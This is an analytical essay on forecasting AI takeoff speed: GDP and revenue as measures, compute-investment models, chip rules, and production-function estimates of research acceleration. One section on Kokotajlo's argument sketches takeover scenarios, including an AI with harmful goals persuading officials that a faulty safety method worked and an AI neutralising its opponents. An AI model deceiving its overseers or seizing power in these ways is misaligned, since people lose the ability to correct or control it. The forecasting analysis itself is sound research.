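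Methods can improve in months, but applications take longer because a product has to work reliably in a particular setting. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning.

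Diffusion is slower still, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, as it did with electricity. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by staff at the US Federal Reserve, assumes the same order of events, though not necessarily the same delays. It puts its indicators in sequence, with better and cheaper AI first, broad adoption and investment next, and measurable gains in productivity last.

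If diffusion takes up most of the time between starting research and widespread use, faster research changes little. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, a reliable product another four, and adoption across the economy another fourteen. Making the research four times as fast shortens the process from 20 years to 18.5.

The argument is least convincing when applied to AI companies. A company that builds a better coding model can give it to its own engineers the same week, without waiting for a regulator or a customer. AI could therefore spread slowly through hospitals but very quickly through AI research, and economic output would then be a poor guide to research speed.

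The outside world might still limit AI capability itself. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that many sceptics expect AI to need data from other fields before it can surpass experts in them. Automating AI research would not by itself remove that obstacle.

Large differences in AI capability can also produce only small differences in output. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same basket of goods then costs 55% as much, so the same spending buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI made the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same spending would buy about 2.0 times as many. Living standards would be similar in the two cases, but output would barely reflect a thousandfold difference in cost that matters for measuring AI.

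### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, says he thinks economic output is the wrong thing to measure. To him, the important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen when a dangerous system starts operating, or years earlier if weaker systems have made the situation impossible to repair.

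Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI progress. But they might require different capabilities, and each would follow its own capabilities after a different delay. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why, and gives several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- **Cost.** Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than they are. A single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction.
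- **Secrecy.** Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never reaches the market.
- **Persuasion.** An AI with harmful goals might only need to convince the people in charge that a faulty safety method had worked. That is probably easier than building new industries.

Kokotajlo also argues from history. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, even though world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. The industrial revolution started around 1760, but growth did not speed up markedly until around 1850.

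A commenter on the post disputed this with population figures. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Both rates were high compared with earlier millennia, so an observer in 1700 might have noticed a change. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker evidence than it had seemed. The example is also an odd test of the claim, because Christiano's definition uses world output and the growth was fastest in a few countries.

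Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy each generation before a substantially better one arrived. They disagree partly about whether taking power requires the same slow work as raising output. Output should rise first if an AI needs factories and millions of robots to take over, but it may not change at all beforehand if the AI only needs to win an argument inside one government.

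Christiano's recent forecasts are closer to Kokotajlo's on this point. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. His main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so if superintelligence arrived that soon, the boom Christiano predicted in 2018 would not have come first.

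So Kokotajlo's reply is a good argument against using output as an early warning. A government that waits for growth to speed up before it acts could act too late, and the argument holds as long as this is reasonably likely. Kokotajlo admits that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

The reply also weakens the case for using output to measure how sudden a takeoff is. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government combines a country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output then doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though people lost control almost at once.

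But the reply is no objection to using output to measure what AI does for production and living standards, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim it is. Kokotajlo's preferred measure, the point of no return, is also hard to use, because nobody publishes its date and people might disagree about whether they had passed it. Cotra once proposed a compromise, defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if everyone who could profit from it used it. This definition keeps slow adoption from affecting the measure, but it also loses the main advantage of output, since no statistical office can measure what would happen if everyone adopted a technology.

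### Company revenue as a middle case

AI companies' revenue is a possible compromise between testing models and waiting for GDP to change. Customers pay for a model only if they find it useful enough, and their payments show up long before a rise in national productivity does.

When the AI Futures Project introduced its new model in December 2025, it included a very simple forecast based on revenue. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year between them, and the total was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, at the end of 2031. The forecasters admitted that there was something silly about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. They gave the method some weight anyway because AI could in principle do every kind of work. (A factor of 4.1 is also above the threefold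 borderline in the earlier calculation. If AI's output kept growing as fast as this revenue, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.)

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had a more careful version. It relates the leading developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark scores. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so the fitted curve is:

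revenue = current revenue × 10<sup>(index − current index)/15</sup>

The forecasters then guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. If they guess 30 times its current revenue, the index would have to rise by 22 points, which would take about 18 months at the current pace of 15 points a year. Because revenue is tied to capability instead of the date, the forecast can change if data-centre construction slows down or AI speeds up research.

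The curve implies that revenue will keep growing tenfold a year if capability keeps improving at its current pace. Anthropic had grown that fast for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown, and their median forecast was five- to sevenfold growth a year. They made most of that adjustment by judgement, because the curve leaves out how a company divides its chips between research and customers, and how much profit it makes on each sale. At sixfold growth, the same 30-fold increase would take 23 months.

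The threshold is also uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention one possible sign that an Automated Coder is close: AI coding products are about to earn more than all software engineers combined. But competition could make these products so cheap that they do all the engineers' work for a tenth of the engineers' pay, and their revenue would then never pass that threshold.

At every stage, revenue depends on price as well as on how good the AI is. If a company halves its prices and its customers use twice as much AI, revenue stays flat, even if the new model is far better. A company can also lose revenue to a good rival without its own models getting worse. Revenue can rise without any improvement in AI when firms start using last year's model. And a company that moves chips from its customers to its researchers may earn less while its research speeds up.

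OpenAI's revenue shows how hard such figures are to interpret. It first passed $1 billion a year in 2023 and was on course to pass $10 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. The company projected $100 billion for 2028, and Epoch AI could find no other company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly. In October 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. That gap could reflect weaker models than OpenAI expected, stronger competitors or an overly optimistic sales plan, and the revenue total alone isn't enough to tell which.

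*AI 2027* offers a more direct comparison. When its authors graded the scenario, the leading companies' revenue was about 80% of the predicted level, but they estimated the research speed-up at only 17% of its predicted level. Someone who checked only revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule.

In August, Lifland and colleagues gave revenue less weight than coding uplift, mainly because they found it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what revenue it would bring. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) doesn't list revenue among the methods in its November summary. They based that update largely on METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. The same month, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. These trends don't have to conflict, since faster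 progress inside the company can take time to reach customers, and prices may fall when it does.

### The American economy in November 2026

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the US economist Jason Furman estimated how much the construction of data centres had changed the economy by late 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to compare this spending with what it would have been if its 2015–2022 trend had continued.

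By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went to imports, which don't add to American output. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP, roughly the same as the increase in the full simulation. Adding the stock-market boom, which leads households to spend more by making them richer, raised the total to 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

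A year earlier, Furman had reported that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of GDP (Fortune, 2025). The 92% is one category's share of a small amount of growth, with no deduction for imported equipment, whereas the 0.3% is the difference between the actual economy and a simulated one without the boom. Furman warned at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have replaced about half of the growth.

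Neither figure measures how useful AI is. The simulation's inputs are spending and share prices, so it would give the same 0.3% if the new data centres stood idle. A bubble in AI investment would raise GDP too, at least for a while, which weakens the claim that output is hard to distort.

Productivity is the more relevant figure, since it should rise if AI helps people produce more. Furman thought there were signs of this but called them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff were also cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and attributed the recent rise in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

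Productivity figures depend heavily on how economists adjust them. In the year to early 2026, output per hour of work grew by about 2.5%. A broader measure, which counts equipment as well as labour and removes the effect of using both more intensively, grew by only 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. However, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the US has entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, measured productivity stagnates or falls while firms spend time and money learning to use a technology, before rising. Weak figures could therefore mean that AI isn't very useful yet, or that firms are still reorganising around it.

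These data are good evidence against the claim that AI had already transformed the American economy by late 2026, but they show very little about research speed. Suppose the leading AI companies pay their researchers $20 billion a year, or about 0.06% of US GDP. If AI doubled what those researchers discovered, GDP would hardly change at first, because national accounts value research that a company does for itself at roughly what it cost. The discoveries would affect output only later, once people bought and learned to use products based on them. Furman's estimates would therefore look much the same whether AI had doubled research speed or left it unchanged.

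The most relevant number for research is probably the $840 billion, because some of that money buys the chips researchers use for experiments. In the Federal Reserve's model, an end to the boom would cut growth by about half a percentage point the following year, which is far from a recession. AI researchers might be affected much more, since they would lose compute they had expected to have.

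## The view that research speed cannot be forecast apart from investment and politics

An AI company that loses chips it had counted on will make slower progress, even if AI helps its researchers as much as before. This is the basic objection to forecasts that hold compute fixed. Compute is one of the main reasons AI has improved so fast, and companies get more of it only if someone pays and governments allow it. Holding compute fixed also leaves out a feedback loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips to train still better AI.

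The speed-up from AI depends on compute, because automated researchers need chips to run on and to do experiments. AI that makes research five times as fast at a company with ten million chips might make it only three times as fast at the same company with one million. People who hold compute fixed could still say that they mean to isolate AI's help first and add the chips later, but they have already assumed some level of compute in any speed-up they quote, and investors and governments decide what that level will be.

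### Davidson's 2023 model, where spending follows a schedule

The takeoff model that Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy gives an idea of how much a fixed-compute forecast can leave out. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run from three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The quantities multiply, so their growth rates add if growth compounds continuously. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that spending would then rise on a schedule. Before counting any help from AI, software efficiency would grow by 31% a year, computation per dollar by about 23% and the world's spending on chips by about 23%. For a few years, the largest training run would also take a rising share of the world's chips, which adds another 72% a year. Software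 accounts for only about a fifth of the total growth rate during those years, and about two-fifths once the share stops rising.

Those fractions are probably too low for today. Davidson deliberately assumed slow software progress, with a doubling time of over two years, while Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year. In their later simulation, Davidson and Houlden attributed half of recent progress to software, which still leaves half for compute.

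The model included politics from the start, but only as a number in its spending schedule. Davidson based that schedule partly on the growth of wartime munitions production and of American defence and space research after the Second World War, both of which governments paid for.

AI then speeds all of this up by helping with research and raising world output. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. The table gives the median doubling times, in years, from Davidson's simulations.

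| Time before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Computation per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Near the end, chips improve almost as fast as software. This weakens the case for assuming fixed compute less than it seems to, because a better chip design doesn't improve the chips a company already owns. The model also assumes no deployment delays, so chip factories benefit from each new system at once. Davidson admits that this makes world output grow too fast, but expects delays in chip production to be short because there are fewer rules and no wary customers.

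The model's main weakness as economics is that it doesn't represent investment as a decision. Davidson says it doesn't represent firms' incentives and calls its assumptions about spending "hacky". After the wake-up, spending in the model would keep rising even if AI products lost money.

### GATE, where spending is a choice

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's model and replaces the schedule with a decision. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and tries to give a typical household as much benefit from consumption as possible over time. The planner works through a loop:

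1. The planner divides world output between consumption, chips, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.
2. Software research makes every existing chip more useful. Research on chips improves only the chips that factories make afterwards.
3. The stock of chips grows with purchases and loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. Buying a lot at once is disproportionately expensive, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production.
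4. The planner uses some of the effective compute to train models, so that AI can do more kinds of task, and the rest to run "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do.
5. Digital workers, people and capital produce the next round of output. The tasks AI can't do hold back the total, as they do in a real firm.
6. The planner divides this larger output, and the loop starts again.

The link from money to software research in *GATE* is a single equation. Leaving aside any upper limit on software, it is:

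growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S<sup>−φ</sup> × I<sup>λ</sup>

S is software efficiency, I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra money helps, and φ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With the default values of 0.14 for λ and 0.32 for φ, doubling the budget makes software improve only 10% faster. To keep the growth rate steady while software becomes ten times as efficient, the planner would have to raise the budget about 190-fold.

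Extra money speeds up research so little because it must first be turned into research labour. In GATE, doubling the budget increases research labour by only about 27%. Doubling research labour would speed up progress by about 32%. This estimate is based loosely on the history of the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data.

In Davidson's model, better software directly supplies more AI researchers. In Epoch AI's GATE model, better software must first raise world output, and the planner must then spend some of the gain on research. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's version. They note that Epoch AI's approach makes takeoff less extreme, although GATE's timelines are a little shorter.

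Greenblatt's review of GATE, *Comments from Ryan*, is harsher. Greenblatt thinks GATE shows better than earlier models how money from automation pays for new chip factories. But as far as Greenblatt could tell after about three hours with the paper, its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that outperforms human researchers in speed or quality. GATE also doesn't seem to track the compute used for research experiments, which Greenblatt believes is more than the compute used for training.

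These are serious faults in a tool for estimating research speed. GATE is more useful for thinking about chips, though its numbers need care there too. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. For comparison, the American data-centre boom takes up 2.5% of US GDP. Epoch AI calls the 20% unrealistic and advises against treating any of the results as precise predictions. (Growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year.)

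The planner spends so much partly because it knows in advance which tasks each amount of compute will automate. Real investors don't know this, and an optional setting that makes the planner learn as it goes can reduce early spending. With either setting, the planner buys chips before they earn anything, because of what they will earn later. Real investors who expected a large research speed-up would do the same. A credible forecast of research speed could therefore change the amount of compute on which the forecast was based.

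### Ceilings on software

Both models limit how efficient software can become. The default maximum in GATE is 10,000 times the efficiency of early 2025, while the maximum in Davidson's model is a trillion times the starting level.

GATE slows software progress in proportion to how much of the distance to a ceiling, counted in factors of ten, software has already covered. Under the default ceiling of 10,000, a hundredfold gain covers half the distance, so software then improves at half its full rate. Under a ceiling of a trillion, it would still improve at five-sixths of its full rate. If the full rate is tenfold a year, a company with frozen compute starts with four years' worth of full-rate progress available under the lower ceiling and twelve under the higher one. If GATE's default is right, research without new chips will run out of improvements fairly soon, so money matters early.

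The case for capping software efficiency gains at 10,000-fold is weak. Epoch AI calls the parameter highly speculative and offers three rough ways to estimate it. The first starts from the least computation that could in principle train a leading image-recognition system, and suggests a ten-billionfold gain. The second, which Davidson also used, compares AI training with the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, and suggests a trillionfold gain. For the third, Epoch notes that efficiency has risen about 10,000-fold since 2014 and considers another 10,000-fold gain more likely than not. But a gain that software will probably achieve is a strange choice for an upper limit. The paper gives the default as 10,000 in its table but 100,000 in the discussion below it. Users can raise the limit, but only to 100 million. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low.

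### Does AI's value come from research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work, not research, which fits GATE's emphasis on the wider economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise and answer their argument. If Erdil and Barnett are right, ordinary customers will largely determine how much money there is for chips.

They point out that, by economists' estimates, research explains only about 20% of the growth in output per hour of work. Most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, research contributes 0.4 percentage points, and doubling that contribution would raise growth to only 2.4%. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most of AI's value may come from outside research, but that automated research would still lead to huge capabilities in a short time.

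The reply seems right about research speed, since the 20% is an average for the whole economy over a period when people did the research. The figure is better evidence about who will pay for the next data centre.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated research can keep accelerating itself for long. They put the returns to research, r, near or below 1 once they account for the need for experiments and data, and they expect less than a tenfold gain in efficiency before progress slows. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r works out to about 4, partly because they give more weight to improvements that let AI do entirely new things.

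Erdil and Barnett think companies might automate AI research only after most other work, because it takes a broad range of skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this to happen early, since AI companies have a strong incentive to start with their own jobs, have plenty of data about them and need no robots to do them. Experience so far supports the second view, as coding was one of the first jobs that AI changed substantially. But coding is only part of research, and choosing which experiments to run may be much harder to automate.

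Economic theory gives Erdil and Barnett some support. Trammell and Korinek review models in which AI can do essentially all work, and conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would make growth rise sooner but might not be enough to cause the rise by itself. These conclusions are about economic output rather than AI capability.

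### Two loops that may only work together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, published in May 2026 by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a fourth co-author, models a technological feedback loop and an economic one. The technological loop runs between fields of research. Better software can help design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve the software. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

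Diminishing returns to research work against both, and growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops is greater than this drag.

The two loops together can speed up progress even when neither could alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of technology takes twice as much research effort as the last. If each doubling multiplies the available effort by 1.5 through the technological loop and by 1.4 through the economic loop, progress slows down with either loop alone. Together they multiply the effort by 2.1, so each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the infinite series of doublings would be over in 21 years, an end point economists call a singularity. In reality, some physical limit would stop the process first.

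In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. The result holds even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, since forecasters disagree about how fast automation will advance.

In the median case of a 2025 simulation by Davidson and Houlden, who also contributed to the new result, progress eventually slowed when compute was held fixed. The new result suggests that research could keep accelerating if it also led to better chips and brought in more funding. A forecast that assumes fixed compute can therefore be wrong about whether a takeoff slows or keeps accelerating, as well as about its speed.

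### A chip rule and a postponed training run

GATE lets users simulate a tax on chips or a cap on the size of training runs, but they have to guess what governments will do. Two events in November 2026 show how much the effects of government decisions can differ.

A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres abroad had let Chinese AI companies use Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that one of these companies, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

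If Moonshot is right and each release is as big an improvement as before, its progress would be half as fast, even if AI helped each of its researchers as much as it did in October. No estimate of researcher uplift would have predicted this. But Moonshot's expectation is only a guess about a worst case. The government may grant some licences, and Moonshot might make each release a bigger improvement.

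The other event was a voluntary delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled this as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

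There are good reasons to expect a six-week pause in Anthropic's largest training run to delay research by something like three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pause, as does work at other companies. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late can also use methods about 30% more efficient. The estimate of 2 to 3 days comes from a model and nobody can check it, but it seems right that pausing one company's largest training run delays research by much less than the length of the pause. A chip shortage is different because it also slows the experiments that produce better algorithms.

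### "Assuming no deliberate slowdown"

Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach a given level if nobody deliberately slows it down, and treat the chance of a slowdown as a separate question. Davidson's 2023 estimates allow for ordinary testing but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. Lifland and colleagues go further in their August 2026 forecasts and assume that development is as fast as technically feasible.

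To turn conditional forecasts into an overall one, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each political outcome is. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a slowdown, and the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 20% with a slowdown and 50% without one. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. Two people who disagree about the 38% can compare their separate estimates to see whether they disagree about AI or about governments.

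The conditional forecast is also more useful to a government deciding whether to act. If forecasters already assumed that regulators would step in, regulators might see the late date and conclude that they didn't need to.

But the condition is vague. Anthropic's six weeks would break the assumption of maximum speed, but would probably count as normal caution under Davidson's assumption. It's unclear whether the chip rule counts as a deliberate slowdown, since it restricts some companies but not their competitors. And if a large slowdown happens, nobody will be able to check the forecast for a world without one.

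A forecast of how fast AI will improve "if nobody slows it down" can be read in two ways. Forecasters usually mean how fast AI would improve if the slowdowns were removed and everything else stayed the same. But the condition can also mean learning that nobody had slowed AI down by 2030. Governments are most likely to step in when AI is improving alarmingly fast, so this would be some evidence that progress had been unremarkable. Someone who reads the condition this way will give later dates.

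The assumption also rules out only deliberate slowdowns. A stock-market crash that halved spending on chips would be consistent with it, so the forecaster still has to predict investment.

### How long can a forecaster hold compute fixed?

If a jump in AI revenue prompted a company to start building a chip factory tomorrow, the factory would produce its first chips about two years later. Over a few months, extra spending mostly shifts existing chips and orders from one buyer to another. Over a year or two, the world's supply of chips grows, but a forecaster can estimate much of that growth from factories already under construction. After that, the supply depends on how much AI earns and what investors expect, so the forecast needs a model of the economy.

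Treating compute as fixed is a good approximation for a software intelligence explosion but not for slower progress, because the error depends on how fast software improves compared with compute. Suppose that compute doubles once a year. At the median starting pace in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software doubles every 11 days. Over four months it would double 11 times while compute completed a third of a doubling, so ignoring the new chips would miss about 3% of the progress. If software doubles only twice a year even with AI's help, new chips provide a third of the progress, whether the period is four months or four years.

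This makes the assumption somewhat circular. A forecast with fixed compute is at least consistent with its premise if it gives a takeoff of six months, but if it gives five years, the forecaster should start again, because companies would have replaced most of their chips by then.

The two-year delay also applies only to increases in compute. A company can lose rented chips in a month if its supplier doesn't get a licence or its investors stop paying. The progress possible from software alone is therefore a lower limit on total progress only if the company keeps the compute it has. A forecast that held Moonshot's compute at its October 2026 level could be too optimistic almost immediately.

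## How much faster research goes when researchers work faster

Forecasters agree that making researchers ten times as fast makes algorithms improve less than ten times as fast, even if the company keeps all its compute. They disagree about how much less, so two people who agree on how much faster researchers work can reach very different estimates of how much faster research goes.

### Amdahl's law

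Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/u)

The symbol s is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can't speed up, and u is how many times faster the rest becomes. If researchers spend 10% of their time collecting data from people, and AI can't help with that, research as a whole can never go more than 10 times faster, even if everything else takes no time.

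Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Amdahl's law doesn't rule out the large multipliers in *AI 2027*, though some people conclude that it does. The law applies to a fixed list of tasks, they say, and better researchers can change the list. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help run them. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to cap the speed-up at 2. But if each experiment the AI chooses is worth three of the old ones, research goes three times as fast even though nobody runs experiments any faster.

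The reply is right about the logic, but how much it matters depends on how much better the choices can get. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who thought that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers, from better choice of experiments alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could gain a factor of at least 1,000. The first figure is a few people's opinion of their colleagues, and the second is an extrapolation far beyond any human researcher. Better choices also save time only on work that grows with the number of experiments, which excludes keeping a data centre running or finishing a long training run.

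The ceiling can also rise because AI learns to do more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. By Amdahl's formula, cutting that share from 20% to 10% would raise the ceiling from 5 to 10. By design, the model leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, which would remain even if AI did every task.

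### Combining labour and chips

Economists describe that shortage with a production function, an equation for how much research a company gets from its inputs. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = K<sup>γ</sup> × L<sup>1 − γ</sup>

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. All three are relative to what the company would have without AI's help, so each starts at 1. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, γ equals the share it spends on compute.

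A more general version is the constant-elasticity function:

F = (γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. (ρ expresses the same information in a form that suits the equation.) When σ is 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research, however much labour the company has. When σ is 0, extra labour adds nothing without extra compute.

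Suppose that AI makes researchers ten times as fast but doesn't change how much compute they have for experiments, and that the two inputs have equal weights. With Cobb-Douglas, F is the square root of 10, so algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and F is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. This is Amdahl's formula again, with compute in place of the work that stays slow, so F can't exceed 2 however fast researchers become.

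| Elasticity σ | Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a tenfold uplift | From a hundredfold uplift | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Overall capability speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because it also depends on training compute. If algorithms supply half of all progress and training compute grows as before, then with Cobb-Douglas the overall pace is 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5, or about 2.1 times the old rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is about 1.4 times.

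The elasticity makes little difference at first but a great deal as the uplift grows. A tenfold uplift gives similar results at elasticities of 1 and 0.83, but the speed-up has a ceiling only at 0.83. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, in that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would be a real bottleneck, but it would still allow a drastic speed-up, unlike a ceiling of 2.

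### Cotra's calculation in reverse

The same equations can turn a measured acceleration into an estimate of how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, and reasons backwards:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress. If AI doubled the overall pace through better algorithms alone, algorithmic progress must have become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
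2. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, the labour uplift is the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. That makes it 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months it might need to be about 10.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the uplift Anthropic's staff informally report. The figure means each researcher does ten days of work in a day. This is better than having nine new colleagues, because ten people working in parallel get in each other's way.

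The first step is the most reliable. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range covers both figures. The range would be too low if algorithms normally supplied much less than half of progress, and too high if Anthropic's training compute had also grown unusually fast.

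The second step depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. Ho and Whitfill guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. The labour uplift would then be the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27. If the weights stay equal, lowering the elasticity to 0.83 gives an uplift of 4.5 to 12, and raising it to 2 gives 3.3 to 6. Because the range is so wide, it isn't very surprising that one version of the calculation agrees with what the staff say.

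With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no labour uplift could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, because the ceiling is 2. So if AI did double Anthropic's overall pace, compute can't be that tight a bottleneck, unless part of the acceleration came from somewhere else, perhaps from extra compute for experiments. If Anthropic gave its researchers twice as much compute as the old trend implied, half the labour uplift would be enough in Cotra's Cobb-Douglas function.

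### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies bought. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. If the ratio hardly changed, companies probably need them in fixed proportions. The estimating equation is:

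ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

One estimate, based on 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, puts the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute at 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace compute, and a shortage of chips would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. The largest models keep growing, and a test big enough to be informative in 2018 may reveal little about a model ten thousand times the size. So they divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-full-scale experiments it could run. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra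 researchers are useless without more large experiments.

An invented example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger. Each unit of compute then costs a tenth as much, but a full-scale experiment costs ten times more. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on compute, they are shifting money towards something that got cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. But if we count experiments instead of units of compute, they are spending a larger share on something that got more expensive, which is what buyers do when they can't do without it.

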